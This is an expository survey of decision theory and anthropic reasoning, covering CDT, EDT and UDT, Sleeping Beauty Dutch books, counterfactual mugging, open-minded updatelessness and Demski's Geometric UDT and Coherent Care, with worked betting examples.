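Demski was interested in the result mainly for what it showed about counterfactuals, an agent's expectations about what would happen if it acted differently. For a couple of years he had defended the view that CDT and EDT agree once you represent a decision problem carefully as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows show what depends on what. On this view, you predict what would happen if you took an action by asking what you would expect on learning that you had taken it. When this gave bad results, he blamed the lack of updateless reasoning, which he considered a separate problem.

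A version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes helped change his mind. A perfect predictor first simulates you in front of two full boxes, a small one with $100 and a large one with more. If the simulated you takes only the large box, the real you faces the same two full boxes. Otherwise, the real you finds the large box empty. You now see two full boxes.

If what you see is real, you are certain to take only the large box, and you can't test what happens if you take both. An agent that explores by refusing any act it is nearly sure to take would have to take both, which Demski called "a really weird reason to 2-box". To him, it seemed more natural that you should be unsure whether you are in the simulation. Seeing a full box then doesn't settle what you will do, or even whether the box is full.

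In the Bayes nets he had been using, an agent that updates on an observation has to treat it as true, so the agent can't have this doubt. Demski thought if we allow the doubt here, we might as well allow it everywhere, including in counterfactual mugging. The person the predictor asks to pay might be a simulation it is using to decide whether to give the reward. Even a causal decision theorist who has seen the coin could then have a reason to pay.

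This also made Demski more optimistic that agents could learn counterfactuals. He had assumed that they could never have data about them, since an agent observes only the real world. For example, outside the simulation, an LIDT agent (the kind from the previous section that learns what each action earns) sees a full large box only on rounds when it leaves the small one. It becomes almost certain that it takes only one box whenever it sees that the large one is full, even if its algorithm would usually take both. Demski could make it take one box or both by giving a rich trader in the logical inductor's market a strong opinion about taking both, since no real round would test that opinion.

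But the agent could simulate itself seeing a full box and check what it does. It could also notice that, on rounds when it would have taken both boxes, it never gets the chance. Demski hadn't managed to turn these two sources of data into a working algorithm.

The same hope appears in an answer in the April 2019 LessWrong thread *Would solving logical counterfactuals solve anthropics?*: "you might solve counterfactual reasoning by solving anthropic reasoning". (Demski probably wrote it, since its author had also hoped to combine evidential conditionals with updatelessness.) In the later *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a different route. He had long resisted an argument for CDT because nobody could tell him which logical counterfactuals were correct. He gradually realised that the person making the argument didn't think we needed to know, just as we can invent the axioms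 of probability without knowing which beliefs are objectively correct.

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski suggests that the correct anthropics depends on whether you prefer CDT or EDT, which would make causal decision theorists thirders and evidential decision theorists halfers. He doesn't go further and say whether Beauty should answer 1/2 or 1/3.

### Double counting

Armstrong's coupon, which pays £1 after tails, shows what happens if Beauty picks the wrong combination. In the table, x is the coupon's price in pounds, and Beauty adds up her gains.

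| Pairing | Credence in tails | Coupons she counts after tails | Expected gain | Buys below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with SIA | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 − x | 2/3 |
| EDT with SSA | 1/2 | 2 | 1 − 1.5x | 2/3 |
| CDT with SSA | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 |
| EDT with SIA | 2/3 | 2 | 4/3 − 5x/3 | 4/5 |

A causal thirder accounts for the second coupon after tails in her probabilities. An evidential halfer accounts for it in the stakes, since she assumes she will buy both times. A causal halfer doesn't account for it at all, so she refuses some coupons that would make her money on average.

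An evidential thirder counts the two tails awakenings twice, once in her credence and once in her expected payoff. If the bet is priced at 75p, she expects to gain about 8p by buying, but she loses 12.5p per experiment on average. An evidential driver who uses SIA makes the same mistake. He continues with a probability of about 0.53, which gives him an expected payoff, calculated before the drive, of 1.28 instead of the best possible 1.33.

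Paul Christiano found the same problem in a case where the number of observers doesn't depend on the answer. You are 50% confident in a mathematical statement, and a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. You should now be 99% confident. But suppose that the universe contains N copies of you with calculators like yours, and you care equally about all their winnings. Someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. If it is true, 0.99N copies see what you see and win with you. If it is false, only 0.01N copies lose with you. With the 99% credence on top, the bet seems to be worth

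0.99 × 0.99N − 0.01 × 0.01N × 1,000 ≈ $0.88N.

If you judge a policy of accepting the bet before the calculators give their answers, it loses about $4.50N. The calculator's reliability affects the sum twice, through your credence and through the number of copies who bet.

### Dutch books against Beauty

A bookmaker can turn double counting into a certain loss. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, sets out a Dutch book that Briggs published in 2010. With the stakes rounded to whole dollars, Beauty can take a bet on Sunday that wins $17 on heads and loses $14 on tails. At each awakening, she can take another that loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 to anyone who thinks the coin is fair. On waking, an evidential thirder values the new bet at

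1/3 × (−19) + 2/3 × 2 × 6 ≈ $1.67,

so she accepts it too. After heads she wins $17 and loses $19. After tails she loses $14 and wins $12. She is down $2 either way.

An evidential halfer refuses the second bet, but Vincent Conitzer constructed a different Dutch book that works on her. Two Beauties share a bank account. One coin decides whether the researchers prepare a white room or a black one, and a second coin decides whether they also prepare the other room, so there is a 1/2 chance of two rooms. One Beauty wakes only if there is a white room, and the other only if there is a black one. A Beauty who wakes can rule out the case in which only the other Beauty's room exists, so her credence in two rooms rises to 2/3. Even a double halfer makes this ordinary update.

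Suppose that on Sunday the Beauties take a bet that wins $2.60 if there is one room and loses $2.20 if there are two. Each Beauty who wakes can take a second bet that wins $1 if there are two rooms and loses $3 if there is one. If she assumes that the other Beauty will choose as she does, she values this bet at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3, or about 33 cents, and accepts. Across both bets, the account loses 40 cents if there is one room and 20 cents if there are two.

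This Dutch book requires each Beauty to treat the other's decision as linked to her own, although they see different colours. That is plausible because their situations are symmetrical, and it is a reason to doubt that pairing EDT with the right anthropic rule is enough. Christiano's solution is for an EDT agent to calculate expected utility from its prior, without updating first.

### DiGiovanni's defence of updating

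DiGiovanni defends evidential decision theorists who use SIA, or SSA with a wide reference class. He points out that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet, and nobody can exploit her. If she can't commit, she thinks on waking that tails is more likely, and taking the second bet is her best option. In his view, she has no reason to refuse it just because she would have planned otherwise on Sunday, since she is no longer making Sunday's decision.

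The main question is whether Beauty still has any reason to follow the ex ante perspective after she wakes. If, as Armstrong holds, she can commit herself just by resolving to be consistent, she would rarely be stuck with the second bet. A commenter argued along similar lines against DiGiovanni that if you eventually decide updating was a mistake, you could act as if you had resolved at 15 not to update, since it was only an accident that you didn't know about the idea then. DiGiovanni replied that updating would have been a mistake only from the perspective of some earlier self, which isn't his perspective now.

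He also objects to choosing beliefs for the bets they produce. Whether an evidential thirder double counts depends on how much she cares about her copies. If Beauty had to change her credence to avoid double counting, her opinion about a coin would depend on her ethics and her confidence in EDT, and he can't think of any other subject where beliefs should work like that. Another commenter compared SIA and EDT to two recipes for purple paint, one that adds red before blue and one that adds it after. Someone who follows both adds the red twice. DiGiovanni answered that SIA is about what to believe and EDT is about what to do, so they aren't recipes for the same thing.

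DiGiovanni argues that his opponents' own standard doesn't clearly favour halfers. Besides Conitzer's case, he offers one where halfers count too little of the possible loss. Ten people enter a room and a coin is tossed. If it lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, they all do. Everyone in a red jacket can take a bet that wins $5 on heads and loses $1 on tails. You have a red jacket, and as a double halfer you still give heads a probability of 1/2. If you think all ten decisions are linked, you count a loss of $10 after tails and refuse. If you think unconscious differences make the others' choices largely independent of yours, you count little more than your own $1 loss and accept. But before the coin toss, accepting has an expected value of 0.05 × $5 − 0.5 × $1 = −$0.25 for each person. DiGiovanni finds it plausible that people with the same evidence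 and reasoning could decide differently in this way, though he knows of no peer-reviewed argument for it.

I find his case for keeping belief separate from betting stronger than his case for the bets.

Suppose you can pay $10 for a 1% chance of winning $100 for charity, and you plan to make 1,000 copies of yourself in your present state of mind if you win. Under SIA, you are about 91% likely to be one of the winners, so EDT values the ticket at about $91, although it brings in $1 on average. DiGiovanni grants that this kind of "managing the anthropic news" is counterintuitive, but compares it to problems without copies, such as XOR Blackmail, where he also accepts EDT's recommendation.

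DiGiovanni (2026) extends his objection to decision theory as a whole in *How to not do decision theory backwards*. He argues that a strong intuition about what to do in some case can help you find reasons, but isn't itself a reason. A defender of ex ante optimality would therefore have to show why the earlier perspective matters without relying on the intuition that evidential thirders bet badly.

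### Predictors that don't run copies

Taylor's theorem covers only problems in which things depend on the agent's choice only through exact copies of the agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether different self-locating beliefs could lead CDT to the ex ante optimal policy in other problems too.

Some cases are easy to convert. If Newcomb's predictor is only 75% accurate, you can imagine that it tosses a coin, fills the box at random after heads, and simulates you after tails. This has the structure of Sleeping Beauty, with one awakening after heads and two after tails. A thirder assigns probability 1/3 to being in the simulation, which is more than enough for CDT to recommend taking one box.

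A harder case involves twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who play a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with her memory erased in between, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability

1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora behaves exactly as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and otherwise did the opposite. With six simulations and one real Dorothea, SIA gives Dorothea a 6/7 chance of being simulated. This allows CDT to endorse cooperating with a probability of about 0.88, which is ex ante optimal. But it can also endorse always defecting, or cooperating with a probability of about 0.36, which is the worst policy.

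This exact method works only if the dependence is a polynomial that can be written with non-negative coefficients. For any continuous dependence, Cooper and colleagues can instead use a series of simulation models that approximate the problem more and more closely. If the dependence is also differentiable, they can assign suitable self-locating beliefs without modelling any simulations. In some problems where the dependence jumps, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief always makes the ex ante optimal policy acceptable to CDT.

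The mathematics doesn't settle whether Dorothea should believe that she might be inside her sister's head. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to act exactly as it does, even if nobody is running a simulation. DiGiovanni objects to a similar claim made by defenders of functional decision theory, that you are every copy of your decision algorithm. He thinks he is a human being, not an algorithm, and that we should work out what a decision-maker is before deciding what to do in Newcomb's problem or the prisoner's dilemma.

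## Copies of the agent in embedded world-models, and Demski's work on updatelessness

Sleeping Beauty wakes more than once because researchers arranged it. An agent could also have copies simply because its world is much bigger than it is. Demski and Garrabrant explain this by comparing two agents, Alexei and Emmy, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which began as a series of posts in 2018.

Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. Her brain is made of the same stuff as everything around her and is too small to hold a full model of that world.

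AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, is like Alexei. It considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI itself is uncomputable, so none of those environments contains an AIXI, and it never has to consider how many copies of itself exist. Emmy does, because a large enough world might contain another robot that runs her program and has had the same experiences. If so, her decision affects the world in two places, and she no longer acts through a single "controller".

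### Three problems that copies raise

Demski and Garrabrant list anthropic reasoning, "the problem of reasoning with how many copies of yourself exist", among the open problems for embedded agents. They don't offer a solution.

Demski and Garrabrant list naturalized induction separately. This is the problem of learning a model of the world that includes yourself, and an agent would face it even if it had no copies. Physics describes particles, but an agent starts from what it sees and remembers. Rob Bensinger proposes that the agent keep its introspective knowledge apart from its hypotheses about the universe, and connect the two with a "bridging hypothesis". Emmy's might be that she sees red whenever a certain circuit in a certain robot is active. Demski and Garrabrant aren't sure this structure is right, because it requires the agent to describe each possible world as if from outside, and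 they don't imagine that babies learn like that.

Copies of the agent make the bridge ambiguous. Suppose Emmy knows all the physics of her world, and two robots in it have the same camera readings. She could connect her experience to either robot, and nothing she has seen favours one over the other. How she should divide her credence between them is an anthropic question. Demski and Garrabrant say only that putting the agent in its own model "opens the door" to such problems.

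Newcomblike problems are about how to act when something else in the world behaves like you, such as a copy or a good simulation. They can arise even when you know where you are. In a prisoner's dilemma against your copy, you may know that there are exactly two of you and that you are the one on the left, but you still have to decide whether to reason as if you control both choices. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that you have full "logical control" over exact copies and that this control should drop off sharply for less similar agents, but they don't know how this would work.

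### What an updateless agent still has to decide

Wei Dai and Armstrong had already shown that an agent that ranks policies by its prior doesn't need a credence about which copy it is, but must decide how to add up value across its copies.

Demski has written little about how to do this adding up. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) compares UDT to a utilitarian who maximises the welfare of all your possible selves. These are the selves you would be if a coin fell heads or tails, and the prior already gives each of them a weight. The comparison doesn't settle whether two copies in the same world should count twice.

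The same paper has an example with memory loss. An agent chooses between a red button and a green one. The experimenters then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If an agent using the original version of UDT assigns probability r to the other choice being red, it expects 5r dollars from red and 10(1 − r) from green, so it presses red whenever r is above 2/3. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses the whole policy at once and presses green. If the agent couldn't tell the two turns apart, as Beauty can't, it would also press green every time under the original version.

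### Keeping a secret

The main argument for updatelessness in *Embedded Agency* doesn't involve copies. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be High or Low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then announces a probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars whatever the card is. Bob loses p² if it is Low and (1 − p)² if it is High. If he really believes that the card is High with probability q, his expected loss is

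q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest at p = q, so he does best by being honest.

Suppose that Alice draws a Low card and that Bob is good at predicting how she reasons. If she shows him the card, she loses nothing. But if she is disposed to show Low cards, Bob will infer that a hidden card is High. She then loses $1 whenever she draws a High card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob says 1/2 and she loses 25 cents every time. Before the draw, she would therefore want to commit to hiding it. Once she is holding a Low card, hiding it costs her 25 cents, though the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if the card had been High.

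Demski and Garrabrant treat this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. In the version in *Understanding Trust*, the predictor, Omega, asks you for $10 if a fair coin lands heads, and the reward after tails is $100. Before the flip, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After heads, ordinary CDT and EDT agents refuse because paying can only lose them money, while a UDT agent pays.

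However, UDT's advice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that could arise. An embedded agent is too small to do this, and some possibilities will only occur to it later. Choosing a policy is also much harder than choosing an act, since two possible acts and 20 possible observations give more than a million policies. UDT leaves this choice to the earlier self, who may be less capable than the later one.

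### Open-minded updatelessness

Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author who writes as SMK proposed open-minded updatelessness in 2023. Their agent can revise its prior when it thinks of new possibilities, or when it changes its mind about how to set a prior. Demski writes on LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* page that the approach allows some changes in probabilities "without fully updating on evidence".

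Demski argued for the idea in August 2024, in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. He imagines that Omega comes back every week, forever, and asks for another $100 over the same coin toss. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given you $10,000 for every week you would have paid. To a UDT agent, the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first, even though by then it has spent $10,000 on a world it knows isn't real. Several commenters were happy to keep paying, and Demski conceded that the example only persuades people who already share his intuition.

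He preferred another example, Lizard World. Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance that you would end up in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update in the ordinary way, but you find yourself on Earth. If the lizards' reward is large enough, then under UDT you should refuse counterfactual muggings on Earth, even though the lizards don't exist. An agent needs a broad prior to learn, but a broad prior includes many strange worlds like this one.

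A commenter objected that an ordinary Bayesian has the same problem, since she might never eat an apple in case a god rewards people for abstaining. Demski replied that she can at least lower the probability she assigns to that god as evidence comes in. In UDT, only the prior probability of Lizard World matters, so evidence doesn't help. Another commenter suggested that worlds rewarding opposite policies might largely cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but still thought that imaginary worlds would often influence the agent more than what it knew about its own world.

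Demski considers a condition called Eventual Learning. The agent follows UDT, but with a prior updated on its observations up to some point in the past, and that point keeps moving forward. The agent will eventually stop paying for the old coin toss, but if the delay is long enough, it can still pay when Omega tosses a new coin. Demski uses the condition to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, although we rely on learning whenever we assume that an agent knows which decision problem it is in. He doesn't insist that rational agents satisfy the condition.

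The obvious objection is that the agent's earlier self would want to stop it from updating. Demski presents this as a dialogue with a Bayesian, who says that UDT sacrifices money in the real world only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason that is good according to the prior may not actually be good. We aren't sure what our own prior is, or which prior we would endorse, so we shouldn't commit to our first attempt at writing one down. He also points out that nobody had proved that a UDT agent would be content to remain one.

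### Trust between an agent's decisions

Seven months later, *Understanding Trust* gave some first proofs of this kind. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent doesn't want to change it over time. Earlier work had focused on agents that reason by logical proof, for which Löb's theorem makes it hard to trust their own future reasoning. Demski and colleagues credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong's observation is about self-trust and is unrelated to his anthropic decision theory.

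The theorem for UDT 1.1 is that an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, provided that the value of a policy depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that involves self-rewriting, there is another that produces the same behaviour without it, and so is worth just as much. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because a single calculation fixes every choice, so no decision has to trust another.

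The original version of UDT is more realistic in this respect, since it makes each choice separately. But its proof has to assume that coordination failures like the one with the buttons don't happen. The proof also assumes that the agent can estimate the value of its best future choice about as well as if it already knew that choice.

A commenter on the 2024 post had doubted that UDT would tile without such assumptions. The commenter's reasoning was that an AI's decision a thousand years from now may be correlated with the decisions of other advanced AIs, while a programmer's decision today to build in the same behaviour is correlated with the decisions of other humans. The two decisions could then have different values even if they lead to the same act. Demski agreed that ruling this out takes a big assumption, but he expected to need it.

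*Understanding Trust* also shows that a UDT agent can sometimes learn. Omega picks a coin's bias at random and lets the agent watch some practice tosses before the $10 mugging. If Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, a UDT 1.1 agent uses them to estimate the bias, and pays if its estimated probability of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over every sequence of tosses the agent might have seen, the agent ignores the evidence and always pays.

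Demski has since turned to agents that do update. A research project described on MATS's *Abram Demski* page examines when one logical inductor should trust another. The two inductors are different reasoners rather than copies of one, with one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other representing AI progress.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

In the 2024 post, Demski also suggested that the possible worlds in an agent's prior could bargain over its policy. Suppose you start with $500 and Omega will ask you for $100 five times, all based on the same coin toss. If you say yes n times, you end up with 500 − 100n dollars in the world where you pay and 500 + 10,000n in the other. Nash's bargaining solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without a deal, which Demski assumes is nothing for either side.

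| Times you say yes | Wealth if Omega rewards you | Wealth if you pay | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The best compromise is to pay twice. An ordinary UDT agent that values every dollar equally would pay all five times.

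Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, made this into a definite proposal. You divide the prior into hypotheses and work out the policy π₀ that an ordinary updating agent would follow. This is the fallback if the hypotheses can't agree. You then choose the policy π that maximises the product, over all hypotheses i, of the gains

Eᵢ[U | π] − Eᵢ[U | π₀],

where Eᵢ is the expectation according to hypothesis i. The intention is that no hypothesis does worse than it would under the fallback.

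In his example, an AI must learn whether humans value puppies or rainbows, and it starts out thinking each equally likely. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Suppose that, under each hypothesis, value depends only on what happens in the world where that hypothesis is true. Then learning the answer and acting on it has an expected value of 95, while always making rainbows has an expected value of only 50, so an AI using UDT will learn without any help.

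The trouble comes from hypotheses that Demski calls "nosy neighbors", which also assign value to what the AI would do in worlds where they are false. Always making rainbows is now worth 0.5 × (100 + 100) = 100, which beats the 95 for finding out what humans love, so a UDT agent makes rainbows even after learning that humans love puppies. Demski doesn't want to exclude such hypotheses because human values might be like this. Anyone who cares about abstract patterns in mathematics, for example, cares about something that isn't confined to one world.

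Under Geometric UDT, the puppy hypothesis is guaranteed the 90 it gets from the fallback, which rules out a policy of only rainbows. The two hypotheses in this example have nothing to trade, so the AI does no better than an ordinary updating agent. Trade would be possible if Omega ran two muggings on one coin, asking for $100 after heads in one and after tails in the other, each with a $10,000 reward on the opposite side. If you treat heads and tails as separate hypotheses, paying in both muggings leaves each $9,900 better off. With a single mugging, the side that pays gets nothing back, so Geometric UDT does not pay.

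One commenter thought that always making rainbows was the right answer, since under both hypotheses the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which world it occurs in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. Demski agreed that this would be right if humans really valued both things equally. But if they value only one and we don't yet know which, the AI would be risking a catastrophe that it could easily avoid.

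He also admits that the formula fails when two hypotheses assign exactly opposite values to outcomes. Neither can gain unless the other loses, so the product can't rise above zero, even if the AI could improve the outcome under a third hypothesis without making it worse under any other. If the list is so broad that every hypothesis has an opposite, no policy improves on the fallback under all of them.

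### Soto's doubts

Martín Soto worked with Demski on a version of UDT for logical inductors, which *Understanding Trust* describes as "not a very good one". Soto came to think the difficulty was fundamental. Learning a fact helps you when you need to know it, but can stop you cooperating with versions of yourself for whom it is false. If Omega might base a mugging on the trillionth digit of pi, you have a reason not to work out that digit, even though knowing it could be useful elsewhere.

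Soto argues that learning everything and then deciding which facts to use doesn't solve the problem, because the problem recurs in your method of deciding. If that method depends on everything you have learned, you have already updated, and if it doesn't, you are being updateless.

He thinks that updatelessness can also cause conflict between agents. In a game of chicken, a driver who learns that the other has committed to going straight will want to swerve. She may learn this just by thinking about him, so she has a reason to commit to going straight before she thinks any further. He has the same reason, and if both commit, they crash. Soto sees open-minded updatelessness as a way to work out which partial commitments are sensible, but not as a way to remove the trade-off.

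A commenter on Demski's 2024 post similarly argued that you can't have your cake and eat it. Demski answered that an agent could pay Omega some of the time, and so "have some cake and eat some too". The commenter replied that this was like having five cakes and eating two, since you still can't both keep and eat any one of them.

Geometric UDT seems open to the same objection, because somebody has to decide which facts separate the hypotheses. Demski (2026), in *Coherent Care*, more or less accepts this. If all possible worlds belong to one hypothesis, the agent is an ordinary UDT agent, and if the division is fine enough, it updates on everything. He suggests dividing the worlds according to what the agent is morally uncertain about. An agent that cares only about the real world could then count the coin toss as a moral question and refuse to pay Omega. He says he hasn't fully worked this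 out.

### Self-location in *Coherent Care*

Demski's recent *Coherent Care* also returns to self-locating belief. He wants to judge decision theories only on problems an agent could really face, with beliefs that match what happens when it faces them. He calls such problems calibrated and considers two definitions.

Under "observation calibration", the agent's probabilities must match the true probabilities given its observation, but a predictor may imagine the agent seeing things that never happen. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, Omega can consider what you would do if you were certain the large box was full, even if it will leave the box empty. UDT does best on all problems of this kind, as long as someone supplies the right prior.

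Under "subjective state calibration", Omega can't fool the agent like this. It has to imagine someone who knows only that the box appears to be full and that she might be imaginary. Demski had used the same doubt about being in a simulation in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, and it can give an updating agent a reason to take one box. He leans towards observation calibration because it seems more general, though he could imagine deciding that the two are equally expressive.

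The definition that brings in the simulation also needs a rule for counting. Demski's version requires the agent's beliefs to be accurate across the runs of the problem in which she has them. For Beauty, this means counting per experiment, as a halfer does, not per awakening. Demski notes that he could easily modify the definition to resemble either SSA or SIA. He doesn't choose between them, and considers it a disadvantage that the definition "has to bake in an opinion on anthropics".
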